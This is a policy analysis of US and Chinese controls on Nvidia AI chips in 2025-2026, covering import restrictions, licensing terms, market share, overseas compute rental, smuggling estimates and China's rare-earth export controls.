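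In September 2025, Beijing told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025), which cites the *Financial Times* report that broke the story. Like the H20, the chip was designed to comply with American limits. Saari writes that the Cyberspace Administration banned purchases of the H20 on 17 September, but the order covered the RTX Pro 6000D, and the H20 was already under the summer's guidance. Some of the confusion may come from the first version of the *Financial Times* report, which referred to "all" Nvidia AI chips. The newspaper later removed the word, and Bloomberg Law's *CORRECT: China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) records the change. Engadget noted that the September order was stronger than the summer's guidance.

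Saari thinks American officials provoked the refusal. On this account, Chinese companies would stay with Nvidia as long as its advantage and the trouble of switching outweighed the danger of depending on it, and American officials increased that danger by saying publicly that dependence was the goal. This plausibly explains the timing, but Lutnick's remark probably hardened a policy that already existed. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials were urging companies to choose domestic chips over the H20. That year the planning commission also introduced energy-efficiency standards that the H20 does not meet.

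### Washington's terms for the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent. The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. Tom's Hardware reported that officials thought such sales could slow China's drive for independence while Washington held back the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

Until 15 January 2026, the US Commerce Department would normally refuse a licence to export certain advanced chips to China. Since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on that date, the department has considered each application separately if the exporter meets several conditions.

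- Performance: the chip must fall below one limit on processing power and another on memory speed. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify.
- Supply: the sale must not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity away from chips meant for them.
- Quantity: shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number of the same chip that went to customers in the United States.
- Buyers: the Chinese recipient must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use. The exporter must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
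- Testing: an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check samples there before the chips leave.

An exporter that met every condition could still be turned down. The bureau also kept its presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned companies outside China and for chips shipped from third countries. Washington could end access by refusing the next application.

The US government's 25 percent cut of export sales became a tariff on imports. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* explains that lawyers had questioned whether the government could take such a cut, while a tariff was on firmer legal ground. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips must enter the United States for testing, where Nvidia pays the tariff before sending them on to China. According to *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*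 (2026), a summary by the law firm White & Case, the tariff applies only to chips not intended for use in the United States. The required stop in the United States made the offer less attractive to Beijing, which was already worried about tampering.

### Beijing's response, from January to November 2026

By the end of 2025, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Nvidia told Chinese clients that it hoped to deliver the first 40,000 to 80,000 by mid-February 2026. Officials in Beijing held emergency meetings but had not approved any purchases by 22 December, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

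In early January Beijing asked some companies to halt their orders. On 13 January officials called in technology companies and told them not to buy the H200 unless necessary, and that week customs authorities told their agents that the chip could not enter the country. One person briefed on the instructions called them "basically a ban for now" but said this might change, according to Business Day's *China blocks Nvidia's H200 AI chips despite US export approval* (2026), a Reuters report. The officials gave no reasons. They were discussing exemptions for research and universities.

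The restrictions spread in the spring, when customs blocked the RTX 5090D V2, a graphics card made for the Chinese market, while Huang was in Beijing with Trump's delegation. The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports* adds that officials were telling the largest AI companies to stop buying the H20 and RTX Pro 6000D, on the grounds that chips from Huawei and Cambricon now matched them for the relevant work.

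Beijing then relaxed its restrictions, but only for the H200. In July officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training. The total might be fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers and, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), allowed each up to 100,000 chips. Most of these chips had to stay outside the mainland, and Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them.

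By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and small numbers had come in through intermediaries.

| Stage | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders by the end of 2025 | More than 2 million |
| American allowance, if all ten buyers got the maximum | 1 million |
| Total import permits expected in July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |
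| Chips each of several large companies had obtained by November | About 10,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 |

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in China in the quarter to 25 October, about 2 percent of its revenue (Financial Express, 2026). Even if these were all H200s, $2.4 billion would pay for only about 89,000 at $27,000 each. The stock in Hong Kong, which two unnamed people estimated at 600,000 chips, would be worth about $16 billion. Either Nvidia sold most of that stock in earlier quarters, or it has not yet counted the chips as sold, or the estimate is too high.

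Kress did not explain the halt. Political pressure on Nvidia is one possible reason. Huang had resigned the week before over affairs that included one with a woman suspected of spying for China. The day before the announcement, Washington had restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. Dilin Wu, a strategist quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, thought the company wanted to reassure regulators. But Beijing's limits alone could explain the halt, since new shipments would only have joined the queue in Hong Kong. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused delivery before Nvidia stopped, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

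### The instruments

Beijing has no single law against buying Nvidia chips. It combines several kinds of control, most of them unpublished.

- Customs: an instruction to border officials can stop a chip at once, as happened with the H200 in January.
- Import permits: Chinese companies must ask for approval even for chips that American rules allow them to buy. For the H200, officials decide case by case.
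- Guidance: regulators write to companies or call them to meetings. Companies usually comply, because the same regulators supervise the rest of their business.
- Conditions on public money: Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and had ordered projects less than 30 percent complete to remove foreign ones.
- Technical standards: the 2024 energy rules technically bar new H20 installations. Rhodium Group thought they signalled a long-term intention to favour Huawei even if nobody enforced them.
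- Limits on use: officials allow the H200 for training and want inference to run on Chinese chips. Companies could get round this fairly easily, because an H200 can do both jobs.
- Investigations: in September 2025 Beijing found that Nvidia had broken antitrust law. The order against the RTX Pro 6000D followed within days, as Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*, noted.

Beijing has restricted the most contested chips through guidance and customs instructions, which it can easily reverse, rather than putting the H200 on a published list of banned imports. This is modest evidence that it has not settled on permanent separation from American suppliers and may expect to change its mind. But it may have avoided a published ban only to keep Washington from retaliating.

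### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

Nvidia had 34 percent of China's market for data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026, and Huawei had 28 percent, according to IDC figures in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, 2026). Alibaba's chip unit had 7 percent, Cambricon 5, Baidu's chip unit 4 and Hygon 3. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments nearly doubled.

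*Nvidia Çin'de kan kaybediyor* (2026), a report in the Turkish business newspaper *Dünya*, gives Nvidia's share for the whole of 2025 as 55 percent and warns against comparing a full year with a half. For a fairer comparison, IDC's growth rates imply that China bought about 1.9 million accelerators in the first half of 2025, about 1.2 million of them (roughly 64 percent) from Nvidia. Nvidia's share therefore fell by almost half in a year, while the whole market grew by only about 5 percent.

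In October 2025, Huang had said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero (TechRadar, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia's China market share fallen to zero*). He was campaigning against export controls at the time and probably meant official sales of Nvidia's main data-centre chips. IDC did not say which models made up the 678,000 chips it counted. Few can have been H200s, since official deliveries began only in August, and Beijing had been blocking the H20 for almost a year. The count may include weaker cards and smuggled Blackwells.

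Washington bars the Blackwell and Rubin generations, which limits how good a chip Chinese companies can legally buy, while Beijing determines how many of the permitted chips enter the country. If all 700,000 H200s that Nvidia had in stock had entered China in the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share would have been about 51 percent, assuming that Chinese chipmakers still sold everything they made. By this estimate, Beijing's limits account for a little over half of the fall in Nvidia's share from 64 to 34 percent. The estimate tends to overstate Beijing's role, because it assumes that the Commerce Department would have approved all the licences within a few months.

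Nvidia's share could recover quickly if Beijing allowed it. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful product that complies with American rules, worth more than $35 billion at list price. That is about 15 times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper chips in China in its latest quarter.

### The American plan to keep China dependent

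In its July 2025 analysis of the H20 reversal, Rhodium Group distinguishes two American strategies. The Biden administration tried to "freeze in place" the chips that China could buy, so that the gap would widen as American chips improved. Trump's officials were moving towards a "sliding scale", under which Washington would let Nvidia sell China better chips as Huawei's improved. This would keep Nvidia slightly ahead, so Chinese developers would stay with its software and Huawei would lose the customers it needed to catch up.

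Rhodium Group doubted that this could work. It expected Chinese companies to buy the H20 willingly but keep investing in Huawei's software, because after three years of controls they anticipated another crackdown. They would even benefit from doing so under the sliding scale, since Washington would have a reason to offer better Nvidia chips whenever Huawei's improved. Beijing would not accept leaving its economy vulnerable to its main rival, and it had the regulatory tools to intervene.

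Beijing's intervention came to light within weeks. The December decision on the H200 also fits the prediction about rewards, because Washington offered a much stronger chip partly in response to Chinese progress. But the sliding scale only gives China a reason to build its own chips while also buying American ones. Explaining why Beijing would turn down chips it could have used requires another motive.

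### Testing the motives

The security fear explains the August 2025 notices well, since they were strictest for government and national security work, and Beijing had previously restricted Tesla cars, iPhones and Micron's memory chips in sensitive places. It explains the later restrictions less well. If officials believed that Nvidia's chips contained a kill switch, they would have little reason to let ByteDance and Tencent train their best models on the H200. Blocking a graphics card also seems excessive as a security measure.

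The aim of protecting domestic chipmakers explains more of the evidence. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Bloomberg in 2025 that Beijing seemed to be using regulatory uncertainty to create a captive market large enough to absorb Huawei's output, while still letting companies buy H20s to meet the remaining demand. The rule on inference fits this aim because Chinese chips are most competitive at inference. Liu (2026) reported in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* that Beijing was directly pressuring AI companies to use more local chips.

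Huawei already sells everything it can make, so keeping 600,000 H200s out of the mainland in late 2026 does not bring it many extra orders. The benefit would come later, from developers who switch to its software. Moving a company's code from Nvidia's software to Huawei's is expensive, and analysts quoted by Global Times still count that cost among the main obstacles for Chinese chips. A shortage of Nvidia chips pushes developers to switch now, and those who do are more likely to remain Huawei's customers. The shortage also lets Chinese chipmakers charge more. If Beijing is protecting the industry in this way, it is asking AI companies to bear a cost today for a market that may take years to develop.

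Bargaining explains Beijing's restrictions on the H20 better than those on the H200. Reva Goujon of Rhodium Group said in January 2026 that Beijing was "pushing to see what bigger concessions they can get", with Trump due to visit in April. Beijing had reason to think this could work, since Washington had offered the H200 in December after Beijing spurned the H20 in August. Beijing also claimed that the H20 was not part of any deal, which helped its position because it would then owe nothing in return. The tactic stopped working after January. Washington did not offer Blackwell, and Beijing began to admit some H200s anyway. In November Washington tightened its rules on foreign data centres. Beijing's rare-earth controls may also have done more than refusing chips to win the concessions of 2025.

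The remaining explanations are that Beijing expects to be excluded from Western AI or that it is insuring against the possibility. A government sure of exclusion would probably either stockpile H200s or block them completely. Beijing has instead let in a limited number for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and tried to keep inference on domestic hardware.

Allowing Nvidia chips for training but restricting them for inference is roughly what a government would do if it wanted foreign chips but was afraid of losing them. Dependence on foreign chips is less dangerous in training because a finished model still works if the supply stops. Inference has to grow with the number of users, so a company that ran it entirely on Nvidia chips could not expand after a cut-off. Restricting only the inference chips also gives up less than refusing all foreign chips, so a much smaller fear of a cut-off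 is enough to justify it.

The insurance motive explains which chips Beijing lets in better than it explains how few. An allowance of 200,000 H200s provides less than a quarter of the computing power Huawei will probably ship in 2026, and most large companies seem to have received only a fraction of their share. If Beijing cared only about insurance, it would have let in more, at least while domestic chips are scarce. The low number fits better with protecting domestic chipmakers or with a general wish for self-reliance.

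The stock of Nvidia chips in Hong Kong complicates this. Hong Kong is part of China, and Washington probably has little practical means to stop chips there from crossing the border. Beijing could be treating them as a reserve for a crisis while keeping companies from becoming dependent on them. No official has described them this way, and the reserve would be wasteful, because the chips lose value every month and Nvidia or its distributors could send them elsewhere if they still own them. If Beijing does want insurance against losing access, it would start bringing the chips in now that Nvidia has stopped shipping, since it can no longer count on more arriving. If they are still in Hong Kong in mid-2027, protection of Chinese chipmakers would be a much better explanation than insurance.

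## How Chinese firms keep using Nvidia computing

Beijing has kept most H200s out of mainland China, but Chinese AI still runs largely on American chips. Chinese companies rent Nvidia processors in other countries and buy smuggled ones at home, and the authorities have mostly let them. This tolerance is the strongest evidence against the claim that Beijing has already given up on access to Western computing power, because a government that had done so would have little reason to allow it. Since 19 November 2026, a new American rule has threatened the overseas rentals.

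### Where the computing power comes from

In October 2026, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated that China can use AI computing power equal to 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site relaying the *South China Morning Post*. The total includes Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. The table applies the shares that EconoTimes gives for each American source to this total and assumes that the remainder is Chinese chips.

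| Source | Share of China's AI computing power | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips | 37% | 1.7 million |
| Nvidia and other American chips rented abroad | 23% | 1.1 million |
| Smuggled American chips | 22% | 1.0 million |
| Legally purchased American chips | 18% | 0.8 million |

*U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* (Korea JoongAng Daily) puts the rented share at 24 percent. Both figures are partly forecasts. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) describes the Institute's estimate as a share that renting could reach by the end of 2026, rising to a third by the end of 2027.

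Smuggled chips are the hardest to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Much smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch AI estimated the true figure at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. The Institute's figure of one million by the end of 2026 is plausible, but it could easily be wrong by half in either direction. The broader conclusion does not depend on that figure, because without any smuggled chips, American chips would still provide 41 of the remaining 78 percentage points, or about 53 percent.

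Estimates of renting also vary. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that China rented more than a third of its computing power. In November, using a new model, it estimated about a fifth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total in April at 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The Institute for Progress wants Washington to restrict both renting and smuggling, which gives it some reason to stress how much China gains from them.

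The overall shares probably understate how much the best Chinese models depend on Nvidia. The rented clusters are much larger than the domestic ones, which makes them better for training. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* calculates that renting provides a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Carnegie Endowment paper (2026). Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed recent models on Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can only rent or smuggle.

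### What companies want and what the state allows

Chinese companies want as many Nvidia chips as they can get. The October order for more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards is about one and a half times the number of accelerators that all suppliers shipped in China in the first half of the year. The cards are weaker than H200s and, at about $12,000 each, cost less than half as much, so comparing the number of chips overstates the computing power involved. Beijing could also still block them, as it blocked the RTX Pro 6000D in 2025. The size of the order suggests that the companies expected Beijing to let in at least some of the cards.

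The companies also signed rental contracts lasting several years and worth billions of dollars. Tencent reportedly agreed to pay $1.2 billion for capacity in Japan, according to an essay by Chris Miller, a Tufts University professor who writes on the chip industry. Renting gives no protection against a cut-off, because a company keeps nothing when the contract ends, while a smuggled chip goes on working. Yet the Institute for Progress expected rented capacity to grow from about one million H100 equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The companies probably would not have planned such growth if they thought Washington would soon close this route, unless they had nowhere else to get the chips. They seem to have changed their minds only in November, when they tried to secure overseas capacity before the rule arrived, as The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing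 who can log in* (2026) notes.

The state's position is less clear. Its restrictions on Nvidia chips work mainly at the border and in data centres inside China, so they do little to stop a company from using a server in Malaysia. Smuggling, however, happens on Chinese territory. Traders in Shenzhen openly advertise Nvidia servers that American rules bar from China, and Chinese universities have bought them through official procurement. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that an American non-profit searched Chinese procurement records and found only 56 such chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The researchers counted only contracts that named the chips, so the real number is probably higher, but the records alone could not support an estimate of a million.

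According to EconoTimes, the *New York Times* reported that China's Ministry of State Security had helped companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips for at least two years, through a unit that answered directly to the minister. If this is right, one part of the state was helping companies get American chips while other parts were discouraging them from buying the chips.

Jeff Smith, director of the Heritage Foundation's Asian Studies Center, tries to reconcile the two in *China Wants Nvidia Out, Just Not Yet* (*The National Interest*, November 2026). In his account, Beijing's long-term goal is self-sufficiency, but cutting off American chips now would badly damage its AI companies. It therefore keeps most of the domestic market, especially inference, for Huawei, and lets companies get Nvidia chips for training through limited imports, renting and smuggling. He argues that Beijing protested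 the November rule because the rule blocked a channel this policy needs.

Smith's reading fits the evidence better than the simpler view that Beijing has rejected American technology. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission that has recommended tighter controls, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Chinese intend to "either steal the technology or build the technology, or both". His description leaves out the H200 permits and rental contracts, through which Chinese companies were paying for legal access with Beijing's consent or at least without its objection.

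The "not yet" reading leaves open why Beijing eventually wants Nvidia out. A government that valued self-reliance for its own sake would behave this way, and so would one insuring itself against a cut-off. Even a government that expected permanent exclusion would want its companies to train as many models as possible beforehand, because they would keep the finished models. The evidence does rule out that Beijing is acting as if exclusion had already happened. Beijing may not have a settled plan, given the conflict between Huawei and the companies that want Nvidia's chips.

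### The American rule of November 2026

Washington had left the rental route open for years. An October 2023 rule required a licence to send advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly cover a data centre that kept the chips and rented out their computing power. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance that repeated the licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad, but told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop their existing activities. The Carnegie Endowment suggested that Washington might have left the route open for strategic reasons, because renting let the US government watch what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American suppliers, and gave Washington something it could threaten to withdraw later.

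BIS released the new rule on 16 November, the day President Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping, and it took effect on 19 November. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule to stop companies from using "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" to get round existing restrictions. The rule itself, which several law firms have summarised, gives a threshold and names particular countries, but BIS's statement does not.

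- Data centres: a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit also applies to foreign subsidiaries of those companies.
- Diversion: shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up somewhere forbidden. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need one too, except between approved parties.
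- Foreign foundries: factories outside China need a licence to supply certain advanced chips to designers that BIS has not approved or authorised.

The limit for data centres is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or 223 of the newer B300s would exceed it. A company could not easily stay under the limit by spreading its work across sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share computing over a network. Even if the sites were separate, holding the roughly one million H100 equivalents that China rents would take about 1,300 of them.

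Suppliers must also obtain a data centre's records of its customers, including any Chinese ownership or control. If the data centre refuses, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. The rule also covers non-Chinese customers that train models for Chinese companies. These provisions matter because, according to the Hindustan Times, Chinese companies are already exploring access through local firms in Europe and the United States that have no obvious ties to China.

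The rule has several exemptions. Recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users, do not count towards the limit if the supplier reports them, although the rule's introduction seems to contradict this, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). American-owned buyers in the five countries need no licence as long as the exporter files monthly reports. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country, so a Chinese company could still rent Nvidia chips in Virginia. The Carnegie Endowment thinks most Chinese companies have preferred third countries because Washington can more easily collect intelligence inside the United States.

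The rule unexpectedly goes further than its predecessors, with BIS now saying that the 2023 wording always covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. Many companies had relied on a narrower reading, and the government had not enforced the wider one. BIS advises companies that did so to report themselves.

The new rule also formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and Trump's officials had declined to enforce. Washington has thus tightened access to computing power while removing, at least on paper, a control on exporting the weights of advanced AI models.

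Companies can still apply for a licence to supply data centres with Chinese customers, and BIS will consider these applications case by case. It normally refuses to let companies ship Blackwell chips to China itself. ChinaTalk points out that BIS has not said what factors it will weigh, and expects only about a hundred extra applications a year. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS will take comments until 19 January, so it could still change the terms.

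### Effects on Chinese AI companies

The effects began before the deadline. Nvidia's distributors have reportedly told customers that they will not sell chips to anyone who rents any computing power to Chinese companies, even amounts below the limit. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, abandoned a $150 million deal to lease data-centre capacity in Indonesia, according to The Information, as cited by Korea JoongAng Daily. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes spare capacity building up in the region while Chinese developers are short of computing power.

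Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but Reuters reported that the restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule is probably only part of the cause, because a developer would normally have done most of the training for a November release before the rule appeared. Engineers at other Chinese companies had also been complaining of shortages for a year. Moonshot's warning is more closely tied to the rule. The company said that losing overseas capacity could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year.

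The larger companies are changing their budgets. According to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. It is considering spending up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips with Chinese suppliers instead. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. None of the three has decided how much to move, because they don't know how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

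They may not be able to spend the money, because Chinese chips are scarce. At Huawei's quoted price of about 250,000 yuan, 15 billion yuan would buy 60,000 Ascend 950DT cards, about a fifth of what Huawei will probably make in 2026, and Tencent is only one customer. The same rule worsens the shortage by closing a procedure that had allowed some Chinese designers to use foreign foundries without individual licences. TSMC has suspended some of their advanced orders and steered them towards much older processes. Chinese cloud companies therefore expect to invest less in total, and Alibaba may lower its target for data-centre capacity. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

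The Institute for Progress forecast that China's computing power would grow from 4.6 million H100 equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million that is rented. If China lost all of the rented share and replaced none of it, the total would be 6 million, about 30 percent more than now instead of nearly twice as much. American chips would provide about half of that total rather than the forecast 65 percent, so China would be more self-reliant, but mainly because it had less computing power than forecast.

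Domestic production could not fill the gap in time. Rented capacity was due to grow by about 1.8 million H100 equivalents in 2027, twice Huawei's output for 2026. Miller expects the lack of advanced chipmaking tools to limit Huawei's 2027 output to 4 percent of Nvidia's. He thinks the rule will force Chinese developers to scale back their plans for next year and put them at risk of falling further behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

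All of this depends on enforcement by the Commerce Department, which had resisted tighter limits on renting. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back earlier measures to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), an Associated Press report. Miller told the *Wall Street Journal* that even half-hearted enforcement would make the rule a big shift. The distributors stopped selling before BIS had punished anyone, which supports his view.

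### Whether the rule justifies expecting exclusion

Before November, Chinese planners had some reason to think that renting would remain possible. Washington had allowed renting through three years of tightening export controls, and in January 2026 it began to allow H200 sales. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) noted at the time that Congress was moving to restrict renting, and called the signals mixed. The rule has settled the question of renting against China for now. BIS released it while Trump was on his way to meet Xi, which showed that a truce in the trade war does not protect access.

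BIS's new reading of the 2023 rule may do more lasting damage to trust than the licence requirement. A foreign company can adapt to a new rule, but it can't easily plan for a government declaring that three years of openly conducted business was illegal. In the insurance model, this raises p, the chance of a cut-off, for any access that Washington tolerates but hasn't explicitly licensed. Pressure for tighter controls also extends beyond the current administration. The House has passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips.

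The case for expecting permanent exclusion from all American chips is weaker, because BIS can still license renting, the H200 remains eligible for sale to China, and Washington could reverse itself again, as it did on the H20 within three months. Beijing has better grounds to expect a lasting denial of the best chips, such as Blackwell and Rubin, which Washington has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The rule now also restricts the main legal way of using them.

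The rule cannot explain anything Beijing did before November 2026, but it makes Beijing's next decisions more informative. Refusing chips at the border did less harm while Chinese companies could easily rent computing abroad, and it will do more if renting becomes difficult. If Beijing mainly wants insurance, it would then let in more H200s and approve the RTX Pro order. If it refuses both while Chinese companies are delaying models, it either expects a long exclusion or cares more about self-reliance than about the speed of Chinese AI.

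Purchases of Huawei chips will become a weaker sign of what Beijing wants. Until November, Beijing had to press companies to buy them, so rising sales partly reflected that pressure. Now Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have their own reasons to switch. If they adapt their software to Chinese chips during the shortage, they may be less interested in returning to Nvidia even if Washington reopens the route.

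## Rare-earth export controls as a countermeasure

China can answer American chip controls with export controls of its own, because factories in the United States and most other countries depend on metals that China refines. Beijing has timed its largest measures to American ones. The concessions it has accepted in return for easing them are some evidence of what it still wants from Washington.

### What rare earths do and why refining matters

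Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that are fairly common in the earth's crust but seldom occur in rich deposits. Permanent magnets account for about 95 percent of the world's rare-earth consumption by value, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. The strongest magnets combine neodymium with iron and boron, and small additions of dysprosium and terbium help them keep their strength when hot. Electric cars, wind turbines, data centres and weapons use these magnets.

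Chipmaking tools need rare earths too. Lithography machines use motors with rare-earth magnets to position the wafer precisely. Other machines deposit thin films by firing ions at a slab of metal, called a sputtering target, so that atoms fly off and settle on the wafer. Some of these targets contain rare earths. Compounds of the rare earth yttrium line the chambers where plasma etches circuit patterns, because they resist corrosion.

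Mining rare earths is easier than processing them. The elements are so similar that separating them takes many chemical steps, after which other plants turn the separated oxides into metals, alloys and finally magnets. A country that opens a new mine may still have to send the ore to China for processing. In 2024 China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91 percent and made 94 percent of the magnets, up from about half in 2005.

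Rare earths cost little compared with the products that need them. The IEA calculates that they make up less than 1 percent of a car's value, and that tripling their price would make a car only 0.1 percent more expensive. Carmakers could easily pay more, but they can't build cars if nobody will sell them rare-earth magnets. The IEA estimates that $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China would be at risk if Beijing fully applied all its announced controls. That is probably an upper limit, since manufacturers would redesign some products and draw on stocks.

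### The controls from December 2024 to October 2025

China's first large measure covered minerals other than rare earths. On 2 December 2024 Washington announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment. The next day, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) stopped nearly all exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which chipmakers and weapons makers use. It also barred exports of any dual-use goods (with both civilian and military uses) to American military users, and threatened legal action against companies in third countries that passed the goods on.

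China added seven rare earths to its export controls on 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) required a licence to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The requirement also covers their alloys and compounds, sputtering targets, and magnets that contain samarium, terbium or dysprosium. It applies to exports to every country, not only the United States, so European carmakers also ran short of magnets and some had to stop production for a time. Electronic components that Chinese factories make from the same magnets need no licence, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Foreign companies can therefore avoid the licence requirement by buying the components in China, which helps Chinese manufacturers.

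On 9 October 2025 Beijing issued six more announcements, adding five elements, processing equipment, rare-earth technology and battery materials to its export controls. The most ambitious, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), extended the controls to goods made and sold outside China. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export a listed magnet, target or component if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of its value. For example, exporting a $1,000 Japanese motor to Germany would require a licence if its magnets contained $1 worth of Chinese dysprosium.

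A magnet made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology would also need a licence, even if it contained no Chinese metal. CSET's English translation of the notice ties this second test to Chinese rare earths as well as Chinese technology, but the Chinese text, MOFCOM's *商务部公告 2025 第 61 号* (2025), mentions only the technology's origin. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs reads it the same way.

The United States already had similar rules. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, traces the two tests to the American foreign direct product rule and the "de minimis" rule, which covers foreign goods with more than a set share of American content. The usual American threshold is 25 percent, while China's was 0.1 percent.

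The notice gave Beijing a say over chipmakers' supplies, although it did not list chips. Officials would decide case by case on rare-earth exports for logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, memory chips of 256 layers or more, the equipment and materials for making either, and AI research with potential military uses. The 14-nanometre threshold is close to the one Washington set for Chinese factories in 2022. Officials would normally refuse foreign military users but could still grant licences to chipmakers such as TSMC. This suggests that Beijing was more interested in being able to threaten the chip industry than in cutting it off immediately.

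### One application, step by step

Suppose that a German company wants dysprosium magnets for its motors from a Chinese factory.

1. The German buyer signs a certificate stating who will use the magnets and for what, with a Chinese translation, and promises not to pass them on without China's permission.
2. The Chinese seller, the only party that may apply, adds the contract, a technical description and its managers' identity documents, and files everything on the ministry's online platform.
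3. The provincial commerce department checks that the file is complete and sends it to the ministry within two working days.
4. At least five officials in up to three agencies review it. The official limit is 45 working days, or nine weeks, but no limit applies if the ministry consults the State Council or the military.
5. If the ministry approves, it issues the licence within a day. The seller then gives the item's control number on the customs declaration, and customs officers hold the goods if they doubt it.

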